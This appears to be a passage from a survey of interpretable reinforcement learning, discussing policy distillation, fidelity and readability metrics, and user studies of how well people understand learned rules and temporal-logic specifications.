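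States from an agent's own play are a weak test of a description of that agent. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of copying neural agents into simpler policies. In simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained only on states the original agent had visited did worse than copies also trained on the actions the agent would choose in states the copies reached themselves. This is probably because a small mistake takes the copy to states the original agent avoids, where the copy has no training examples.

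Veronese and colleagues compared the rules from the small warehouse with traces from larger or harder ones. The activation rate fell, especially in larger warehouses, but stayed high for loading. In the guarding game, moving the landmarks closer together or further apart made less difference. They conclude that such rules could be worth transferring to harder tasks. But their measure ignores wrong recommendations, so the tests can't show how often the rules would have recommended loading at the wrong moment.

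Even fidelity on new states can predict performance poorly. Qian and colleagues copied a DQN agent that played LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. One copy, a decision tree, agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Another, a logistic regression, agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the agent's return. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, although some are harmless and others cause a crash.

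### Measuring readability without people

A faithful description is useful only if people can follow it. Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace these studies. They started from "simulatability", the idea that a person understands a policy if they can work out its action from the state. They used computing time per decision to estimate the effort of working out one action, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

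The researchers made about 40,000 simplified copies of neural agents, using linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, and small neural networks. Before scoring the copies, they rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation written out. Without this step, copies of the same type got almost the same scores even when one had many more parameters than another.

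Trees scored as more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by computing time, but small networks could beat trees when it was measured by program size. No type of policy was best in every task. A small neural network best balanced readability and return in LunarLander, while a tree did so in *Pong*. None of the copies solved *Seaquest*, whose state has 180 numbers.

Kohler and colleagues argue that the measurements are valid, but their evidence is indirect: the measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. A computer multiplies two long decimals almost instantly, while a person needs pen and paper. Replacing the name `s[1]` with `velocity` makes a program longer but easier to read.

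The study also included no first-order rules, and its method would need changes to handle them. A rule about "any enemy" would have to become a longer program each time another enemy appeared, although a person would still read the same rule. The paper acknowledges that program size would change during a game if a policy had loops whose length depended on the state.

### Tests with people

Most of the available user studies are small or concern related kinds of logic. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks. They did better with a summary that included a table of assignments and a list of rules about the order of tasks than with a baseline summary, though the table may account for some of the benefit. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*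 (2022) asked people to predict a car's steering from logical rules extracted from its network. This tests simulatability directly, but the paper calls it a minimal experiment. The studies of HEX-RL measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they could predict the agent's behavior.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a larger test with much less encouraging results. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, of what the blue team's robots could do. This logic adds conditions about time, such as "always" and "eventually". Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game.

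Participants were right in 45% of cases on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have been right about half the time. Participants tended to approve, and they usually missed the specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal logic helped a little. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

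This task is harder than predicting a single action from a rule, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. Still, it resembles what a safety inspector would do with a readable policy. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found misconceptions about temporal logic even among people with a background in formal methods.

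Researchers can also misread rules they learned and published themselves. Veronese and colleagues describe a warehouse rule under which a robot loads when it carries nothing and is one cell directly below a good shelf. The printed rule instead requires a good shelf at distance 0 to the east and another condition at distance 0 to the south, and it has no condition on the north.

### The number of rules

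In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether learned rules help people play a game. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so participants would not recognise it. Everyone saw example positions with the correct moves, and one group also received explanations generated from a learned logic program. The researchers measured the effect of the explanations as the accuracy of the group that received them minus the accuracy of the group that did not, so a negative result meant the explanations had done harm.

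Short rules that were easy to apply helped people, but more complex ones left them worse off than people who had received no explanation. For example, the rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that creates two open pairs while the opponent has none. The strategy for winning in three moves adds five more rules and also requires the player to think through later positions.

Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns the number of possible programs that a learner would have to consider. With m rule templates, p predicates, at most j atoms in each body and n rules, this is

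$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Four templates, five predicates and two-atom bodies allow 500 possible rules. That gives 250,000 possible programs with two rules and about 31 trillion with five. The researchers expect explanations to become harmful once the number of possible programs is too large for a particular group of people.

The second limit concerns the effort of applying the rules, estimated by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind. The rules don't help if applying them takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. A good intermediate concept can therefore be worth learning. For example, counting open pairs adds a predicate to learn, but it saves the player from searching through future moves. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps both limits but still presents them as conjectures.

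Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity in specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, which seems to conflict with this. Perhaps even their shortest specifications were too hard for most participants.

Size also matters less for following one decision than for understanding a whole policy. A decision tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, but a person needs only ten checks to find the one that applies. In a study by Qian and colleagues, 50 people worked out which action a decision tree would choose in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The tree's conditions refer to unnamed features, such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", so people could trace it correctly without learning anything about the agent's strategy.

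Shortening a description usually lowers its fidelity. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels to make them readable, but they calculated fidelity and return using the full trees, so those scores don't apply to the printed versions.
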